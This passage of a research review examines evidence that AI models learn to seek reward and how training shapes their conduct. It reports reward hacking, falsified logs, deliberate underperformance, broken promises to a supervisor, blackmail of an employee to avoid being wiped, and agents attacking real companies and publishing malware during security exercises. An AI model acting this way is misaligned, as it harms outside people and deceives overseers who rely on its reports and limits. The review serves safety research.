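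Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a checker thinks about what pharmacists will confirm. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and the rest earn 0.4, so the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.404. Reward-seeking earns twice as much, but it is so rare that training has few chances to strengthen it. The essay's equations use p for the share of reward-seeking attempts, R for their average reward and L for the average reward from local skill, all kept between 0 and 1. The initial push on p is proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L), which is about 0.004. The push on L is proportional to (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.24. If both are equally easy to learn, the push on local skill is about sixty times as strong. L reaches 0.8 while p is still about 1%, and by then reward-seeking has lost its advantage.

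Suppose the checker trains on 100 different tasks with the same starting figures, and that the habit of thinking about reward carries over completely from each task to all the others, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. The 100 small pushes on p now add up to about 0.4, but each local skill still gets only 0.24, so reward-seeking takes over before the local skills catch up.

The essay predicts that more varied training will make reward-seeking more likely, and that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it will need. This depends heavily on what transfers between tasks. Know-how can transfer too, as when a checker learns pharmacology on one ward and uses it on the next. If it transfers better than reward-seeking does, variety will have the opposite effect. The essay's model also treats every attempt as either wholly reward-seeking or not at all, and the essay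 warns against taking the model's details too seriously. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* notes that the result can also depend on which strategies an AI happens to try first, because strategies that succeed early are reinforced further.

### Models that think about their graders

Some evidence comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. They looked for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to file a report might reason about whether a hidden program will score the report for believability.

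This kind of reasoning became more common during training, both in tests of the model's alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model suspected an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. That suspicion never appeared in the engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that more recent training runs have shown a similar increase in metagaming.

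In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming increased while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't simply a result of writing more. The reasoning also responded to incentives. In one quiz, the model's talk of evaluation increased over training when it learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when a low score would.

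OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including alignment training, before release. Its effects varied widely:

- In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In a test that gave the model an impossible programming job and checked whether it would falsely claim to have finished, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In the quiz where a high score would prevent deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

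The log test looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model gained better reasons for honesty or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A hospital would have the same problem if a checker stopped mentioning confirmations.

They found no sign that the model had become broadly malicious. It never took on the kind of villainous persona that other researchers have seen in models trained narrowly on bad conduct. It also showed no misconduct in some of the tests that had exposed the wider effects of reward hacking in other models. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during its training. But the 95.2% rate of misconduct in the log test shows that a model can do harm without such a persona.

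Metagaming also occurred in ordinary use, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

These are counts of what models wrote, and a model can think about its grader without obeying it. It can also act to satisfy a grader it never mentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

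### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Testing whether a model's thoughts about the grader make a difference requires changing those thoughts. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, published an experiment that did this. They taught two copies of the same model opposite claims about what its grader would reward.

Each copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. The choice does not affect whether a program works. The documents never described AI models acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies had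 no example to imitate.

The users had to disagree with the grader because an earlier version of the experiment, in which the documents described only one party's preference, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, and it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that follows a grader may be treating the grader's preference as evidence of what users want. If it knows that users want the opposite, it cannot satisfy both.

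The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure in its simplest form. Let f be one of the two styles:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages when they average over several tasks, because a style that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to become more common.

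They measured the gap at four points in the same o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had examined. They used three choices of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks, and set the grader against each of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. On average, the grader's advantage over each of the three increased between the first point and the last, and the estimated probability of an increase rounds to 100% in each case. The average gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

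The increase was clear in short Python exercises, but in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's influence had grown relative to users' was only 17%. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, though they suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some tasks.

These results are informative when combined with Schoen and Nitishinskaya's. During this run, the model came to side more with its grader, but it seldom succeeded at reward hacking and never became malicious. A developer who checked only for cheating or malice could have missed the change.

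### A promise to the supervisor

Using the wrong kind of loop harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model needed a certain editing tool to finish a coding task, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The researchers gave each copy the task about 300 times.

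| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An agent committed to keeping its promises would have low figures in both columns. The late model, like Kant's shopkeeper, usually kept its word when it expected honesty to be rewarded. It broke its promise in 9% of attempts under that belief, the lowest figure in the table, but in 87% when it believed that the grader wanted something else. If a developer had tested it only under the first belief, it would have seemed to become more honest during training.

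In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that passing the tests would decide its grade, made the promise, and used the tool anyway. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but here the model wasn't confused about what its developers wanted.

In a second test, the model faced a penalty unless it falsified figures for a regulator. The difference was again small early in training and large late.

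The individual percentages are harder to interpret than the differences. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behavior, as one would expect if it had assumed this all along. But the early model broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. This would lower the figures in both columns, but it can't explain why the columns differ.

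### Testing the measure on known cases

Nobody knows in advance what motivates a model like o3, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their measure on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party. It failed in part for the version trained to please users, which still scored as leaning slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Even in those three, that version leaned towards the grader less than the original model did, so the measure had detected the direction of the change.

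Højmark and colleagues ran a stronger check on models they hadn't trained. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests by any means, and both had learned to alter the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more than Kimi K2.5.

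The documents never mentioned altering tests. If the models had learned only that one trick, they would have had no reason to adopt the grader's preferred way of writing lists. The larger gaps suggest they had learned something more general about pleasing graders.

The same documents produced very different gaps in models that differed only in their training, which makes it harder to dismiss o3's gap as an accident of the documents. But o3's gap may have grown for a different reason, since o3 seldom succeeded at reward hacking in training.

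### Habit, suspicion and the schoolroom

If Turner is right, a model might behave well or badly out of habit, without regard for the grader. Such habits can't explain the late o3 model's behavior in the promise test, because both copies started with the same habits and behaved differently after learning different facts. A general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards would explain it, but that is what reward-seeking means here. The experiment can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval as a means to something else.

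When the gap is small, habit is still a possible explanation. Suppose a hospital taught one copy of its checker that pharmacists confirm warnings about failing kidneys, and another copy that they don't. If both copies sent the warnings equally often, the hospital could conclude that neither was working for confirmations, but not that they cared about the patients, because a checker acting from habit would also send the same warnings in both cases.

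A model might instead suspect that it is taking a test, as Højmark and colleagues found when they stated the grader's preference directly in the prompt. Both the early and the late o3 model favored the grader, but this tendency didn't grow over training and often shrank. In a few clear cases, a model decided that the stated conflict must be a test and chose against the stated grader for that reason. In one such case, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, gave users the style they wanted. It may have been trying to please a different grader that it imagined behind the test, rather than showing loyalty to users.

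Teaching the facts through documents removes this clue from the prompt. The researchers also searched about 80,000 responses for any suggestion that the facts had been planted. They found one, from a model trained to reward hack, which questioned whether the information about grading was a "red herring". This search can find only doubts that appear in the responses. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the study's announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust what they read in training. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that it will keep working on more capable models.

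The documents and the prompts could both identify motives that the researchers had planted, but they gave different results on whether o3 became more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues prefer the documents, partly because the prompts didn't show the increase that theory predicts, which is somewhat circular reasoning. The results from Redwood's models are a better reason to trust the documents, since they don't depend on any prediction about o3.

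The gap may have grown only because the late model was better at remembering the documents. In ten of the sets of tasks, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% early in training to 11% late. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. But in each of those ten sets, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early model's responses, so the comparison rests on few early responses.

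A related finding suggests a milder interpretation of the coding results. In four sets of tasks where the researchers checked, the o3 models often mentioned the grader's preference in their reasoning and almost never mentioned anyone else's, although they could state both when asked. In many cases, the models may have overlooked their users' wishes rather than weighed them and sided with the grader, though the users would be no better served.

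A model might also associate the word "grader" with school exams. Human writing is full of pupils who give examiners the answers they want, so a model could follow a grader because it has learned that people do this in exams, not because training has taught it to pursue reward. All the versions of o3 had learned from such writing before this training began, so the writing alone can't explain why the difference in the promise test grew from 16 points to 78, though the training could have strengthened the association. The researchers come closest to this possibility when they ask whether a model writing code simply thinks of a "grader" more naturally than a "user". They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't yet done so. They point out that the gap also grew in tasks involving falsified reports and disabled monitors, which aren't routine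 programming. That is evidence against a link with code, but hardly against a link with exams, because tasks of this kind are full of rules and inspectors.

The schoolroom explanation would affect the remedy more than the risk. If the pharmacists didn't appear to be marking how it handled failing kidneys, a checker that treats its task as an exam would neglect them as surely as one that pursues points. But its developers might change its behavior by describing the task differently, without changing the score.

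All the evidence of an increase over training comes from one run of one model, before its safety training, and mostly from short tasks. Before Redwood trained the two downloadable models, the gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that difference may be because the documents described OpenAI's grader, and so may have influenced another company's model less. A hospital choosing between the two models to check prescriptions couldn't rely on either figure, because neither model was tested on that work and a model may follow its grader in one kind of work but not in another.

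## Experiments that change what a model is told about the purpose

Researchers can keep the task and scoring the same and change what they tell the model about the task's meaning, rather than what it believes about its grader. They might tell it who will benefit from the work, or that a shortcut that normally counts as cheating is welcome this time. This information shouldn't change the behavior of a model that responds only to its reward structure.

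### Saying who will benefit

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published a small experiment of this kind in June 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 an engineering task, either with the original instructions alone or with one of four additions, and counted how often the model cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
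|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

These percentages would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If that was the number, the drop from 80% to 70% is only two attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 95% and 70% about one time in eleven. The 95% is therefore poor evidence that asking for intended methods backfires. The Alzheimer's prompt also asks the model to avoid shortcuts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of purpose. But o3 still cheated most of the time, whatever METR added to the prompt.

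*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, which records a one-week project, used the task that o3 had exploited most. The model had to make a training script run faster while producing almost the same trained model as before. It could cheat by copying the finished model and skipping the training, and it did so in all ten attempts. Adding a sentence that forbade copying made no difference, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. When the author added a warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification, seven of ten attempts were genuine. The model went back to cheating when the final version of the prompt dropped the warning and was written as a chatty request from a colleague on the way to lunch.

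A score-modeller would respond this way, since the warning was about the score and the changes that failed were about the task. Ten attempts are few, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The author suspects, however, that o3 recognised the friendly request as invented. If o3 also disbelieved the story about Alzheimer's disease, it might have ignored the story even if it cared a great deal about patients.

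Small changes in wording can also affect a model's behavior for no obvious reason. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 and found them quite sensitive to the phrasing of prompts. Here too, o3 cheated most, often after the researchers had told it not to.

These models are old, but newer ones still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks, and that models sometimes mention in their reasoning an instruction not to cheat and then cheat anyway. He also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models gave an explicit written rationale for 72% of reward hacks. Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. If a model sees a shortcut that way, telling it that the work matters may make it more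 likely to take the shortcut. These figures show that cheating has continued, but they don't compare the effects of different stated purposes.

### When one bad habit spreads

What a model learns about the meaning of an act seems to matter more during training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad conduct leads to broad bad conduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of ordinary questions were misaligned.

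Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the code was identical, the difference had to come from what the requests said about it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread from reward hacking in November 2025. They trained models with the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to build its products, and the models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a function and supplies tests for it. The model writes code that immediately ends the program and reports success, so the tests never run.

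According to Rogero's summary of the Anthropic result, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences between answers guide the model. This eliminated the misconduct in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

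MacDiarmid's team had more success with inoculation prompting, in which they told the models during training that reward hacking was allowed. The models kept reward hacking, but emergent misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

The permission can be emphatic. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* tells the model that the training is partly a search for weaknesses in the tests, and that it would be helpful to exploit them at every opportunity. A hospital could tell its checker something similar about the fault that registers false confirmations on the night shift. The checker would still learn to exploit the fault, but it should be less likely to start falsifying records on other wards.

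### Why permission might help

MacDiarmid and colleagues think a model has already learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct. So training that rewards cheating also teaches the model that it is the kind of agent that does such things. If the instructions invite the exploit, an honest and helpful assistant would use it too, so the model can earn the reward without becoming a different character.

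Dubiński and colleagues extend this idea by suggesting that inoculation will work less well for conduct more strongly associated with evil, such as imitating Hitler. Their results fit this prediction, but they used different prompts and measures for each kind of conduct, so the results are only loosely comparable.

A plainer explanation is that training changes a model only as far as its behaviour falls short of what earns reward. If the model already hacks because of the prompt, it has little left to learn, so little can spread. The opposite procedure provides some evidence for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good conduct. Training on these reduced misconduct more than training on the examples alone, presumably because the model had to learn to be good despite the instruction. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues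 apply the same principle by collecting answers written under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model as if it had written them under a prompt that allowed it.

The two explanations are compatible. In both, the prompt matters because it changes what the model expects an assistant to do. Neither requires the model to care about anyone the cheating might harm.

o3's lack of a malign persona doesn't help us choose between them, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training and so had little practice at the behavior that might have generalized.

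### Misconduct behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a model is trained on requests for insecure code for a class. As before, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added wording like that of the training requests to the questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, including one that said women belong in the kitchen. The added wording mentioned a class but contained no request for anything bad, and it even included a statement that the answer would have no deliberate errors. With the same wording, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

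Another of their experiments used 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. A model trained on them without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same unusual format as in training. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, four never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The models called themselves Hitler almost every time when the test included the instruction.

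The same thing often happened when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that had understood the original instruction as permission would treat this one as a prohibition. These models had apparently learned, at least in part, to react to familiar words regardless of their meaning. The result depended on the inoculation prompt, and a second one suppressed the persona completely unless the test prompt was very similar to it. The effect on general misconduct was much weaker. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation and rose to 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored.

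Other remedies can hide misconduct in the same way. The researchers wrote a set of recipes with poison in every fish dish and left the other dishes harmless. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

None of these models learned by reinforcement, and most trained on text that some other system had written. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing as they did so. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences separately, by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions:

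- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original inoculation prompt if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. After training on its own answers, it gave none under prompts that were merely similar.
- DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, did so 18.4% of the time after training on another model's plain answers, but only 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them.

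The reasoning was usually that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have served as longer, more specific permission to give one. These figures make it plausible that inoculation works better in Anthropic's training than in most of these experiments, but they don't show that no unwanted behavior remains. MacDiarmid's team also tried inoculating by training on rewritten old transcripts, but this didn't prevent the spread.

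There may be an unavoidable trade-off. In a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, the prompts that best prevented emergent misalignment also triggered it most strongly afterwards. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke have argued that inoculation partly teaches a model to behave differently depending on whether the prompt is present. A hospital that trained its checker under a notice about software testing could then see excellent results in every ordinary audit but get falsified records when it actually tested its software.

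### A word with only one meaning

If ordinary words set off bad conduct by accident, developers could try a word that nobody uses for anything else. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new symbol to a model's vocabulary to stand for a kind of quarantine. Before the model had learned to hold a conversation, they trained it on documents about AI systems that behave badly inside the quarantine, for research, and normally outside it. In one document, such a system tells a person with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher then notes that outside the quarantine, the system would have told the person to call emergency services.

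The researchers next trained the model to give risky advice on money, medicine and extreme sports, telling it in an instruction that it was in quarantine. They then tested it without the symbol. It gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not read the documents. Across six tests of broader misconduct, its average rate was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the other model.

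In the most informative comparison, a model saw the same instruction about quarantine without having read the documents, and its misconduct did not fall. The new word reduced misconduct only after the model had learned what it meant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inoculation is only a reaction to familiar strings of text. The documents also helped when they described other kinds of misconduct and did not specifically discuss risky advice.

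The method was a disappointing safeguard. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better at preventing risky advice and about as well at preventing broader misconduct. Prompts that resembled the quarantine instruction brought some of the misconduct back even without the new word. The method worked in a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the results did not hold up reliably in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on invented documents failed to inoculate models against the misconduct that follows from reward hacking. A model can evidently read that an act is harmless in some setting and still learn much the same things from doing it.

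### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to teach Claude why certain acts are wrong, rather than giving it temporary permission to do them.

The team began with invented situations that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed him. In two other situations, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three. The team chose models that had finished their basic training before anyone published these situations, so the training data couldn't have included them.

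The team first trained the model on thousands of examples in which an assistant resists similar temptations, but this worked poorly. They then used the same kind of temptation but had the assistant discuss its ethics and values as it declined. They produced these replies by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to act openly and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. Lastly, they replaced the temptations with examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

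| What the extra training contained | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An assistant resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

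The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

Most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies, since dealing with other people's dilemmas did little good by itself. To write the examples, Claude drafted a reply and then revised it to agree as closely as possible with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document in which the company explains how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that revision, misconduct rose to 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

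They also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters. In the best version, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in a model with little other safety training. Few of the stories related to blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated what the character was thinking. The researchers don't know whether these psychological details mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

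The improvement from the documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where the training encourages it. The hospital's problem is hardest in that situation, because a checker could start with an excellent understanding of why patients matter and then spend months being rewarded only for interaction warnings. These experiments don't show how much of what it had learned about patients would still affect its conduct.

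### How far the lessons travel

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this to explain his team's choice of research, and it is a judgment from experience rather than the result of one experiment.

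The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov's team found that one kind of training generalised much better than another on particular tests, mostly with models from 2025. Lindsey described the usual result of such efforts, including in newer models. By then Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey's list of recent conduct by Claude and other AI systems includes attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. The methods may well have made such conduct rarer, but they did not prevent it.

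He also gives a reason for caution about training on written reasons. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so what they write is a less complete guide to why they act. In the advice experiments, the reasoning was an explanation the assistant gave to the user, and the models' private reasoning was switched off. Training on these explanations clearly changed what the models did, but it may not have made the explanations true.

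### Concern, or a better idea of what is expected

A model that learns from other people's dilemmas and then declines to blackmail Kyle has learned something general, but that need not be concern. A new employee whose handbook gives a reason for every rule can work out what the employer would want in a case the handbook never mentions. Reasons help anyone extend a rule, whether or not they share the values behind it, so they would help the indifferent expert as much as the committed checker.

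Some of the results fit this colder interpretation better. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The damage to the research was the same whatever the name, so concern about it should have held the model back in every case. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model falls back on fiction it has read about AI. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

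One published transcript, which the model produced after the training on advice, is consistent with both interpretations. The model rejects blackmail because it would violate Kyle's privacy and manipulate him. It also reasons that it must show it is the kind of system that "deserves trust and deployment in important roles". Both a person of good character and someone who mainly wanted to keep the job could reason this way.

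To separate the effects of harm and expectations, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They could teach one copy of the advice-trained model that its grader now rewards blackmail and another copy that it doesn't, as Højmark and colleagues did with coding styles and promises. If neither copy blackmailed Kyle, that would count against the idea that the model only acts to meet its grader's expectations, though habit could still explain it. If behavior also changed with how badly Kyle would suffer, in cases where nobody had said what an assistant should do, concern would become a more natural explanation.

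For now, a model's better grasp of what is expected of it explains nearly all the results of these experiments. In the inoculation studies, what a model learned about itself depended on whether the act was permitted. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the decisive step was aligning replies with a document about how Claude should act. The moral frame does matter, sometimes a lot, but mostly because the model learns from it which character to be.

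A model that always acted as a conscientious checker would protect a hospital's patients as well as one that is conscientious in some deeper sense. But a different name changed how Sonnet 4 behaved, and a few familiar words changed how GPT-4.1 behaved. Before relying on its checker, the hospital would need to know what other cues could change the model's behavior, and it can't list them unless the developer tells it what the model was trained on.

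## What models say about harm and what they do

To protect a patient, a checker has to notice what would harm her and then act on it. Researchers have mostly tested whether models notice harm, because they can test that by asking questions. Evidence about how models act came in 2026, when several models attacked real companies and people during security tests and researchers replayed the episodes to find out why.

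### Recognising what matters

Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers. It is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The two are hard to tell apart because a model trained on much moral reasoning can imitate it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. For example, a checker might say that a patient with failing kidneys needs a lower dose merely because doctors' letters often say so. A tester could change the fact that matters, keep the familiar wording, and see whether the advice changes, though an indifferent expert would also pass this test.

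Many tests also spell out the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to notice them. In 2025, researchers compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard ethical vignettes of this kind, the models generally did better than the non-experts at several parts of moral reasoning. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. The second experiment is closer to a checker's job, since a kidney problem may take up one line of a long record.

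Those models are now old, and in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, the disposition to act on them. Someone can know the right thing to do but be disinclined to do it, or reliably do it but be very bad at explaining why. Lazar says his team has mostly studied analytical competence. He concedes that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a PhD in moral philosophy, but he is betting that analytical competence will help with behavioural competence.

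Lazar and his colleagues also argue that models trained to obey rules insist far too much that their users obey them, even when the rules are absurd or unjust. Models aren't always so strict about their own conduct. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test and found reasons to justify it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

### Attacks on real outsiders

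That example comes from an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, which deals mainly with four more serious incidents. In each, a Claude model was working on a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents comprise seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work:

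- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, in four separate runs. In the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
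- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its own target had shut down. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine.

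The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them over its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 over its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

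OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping these cases together, since some agents broke out of containment and others had internet access by accident or design. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

### Evidence that didn't change the plan

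In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models had written. It now describes one fault as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and a second as recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

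The strongest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model everything it had seen during the incident, one item at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly but seldom did while pursuing its plan.

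Researchers at Anthropic then returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue. When they added signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. In one run it wrote that the target might be real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

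With a blunter edit, in which a line of output stated that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A recent reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

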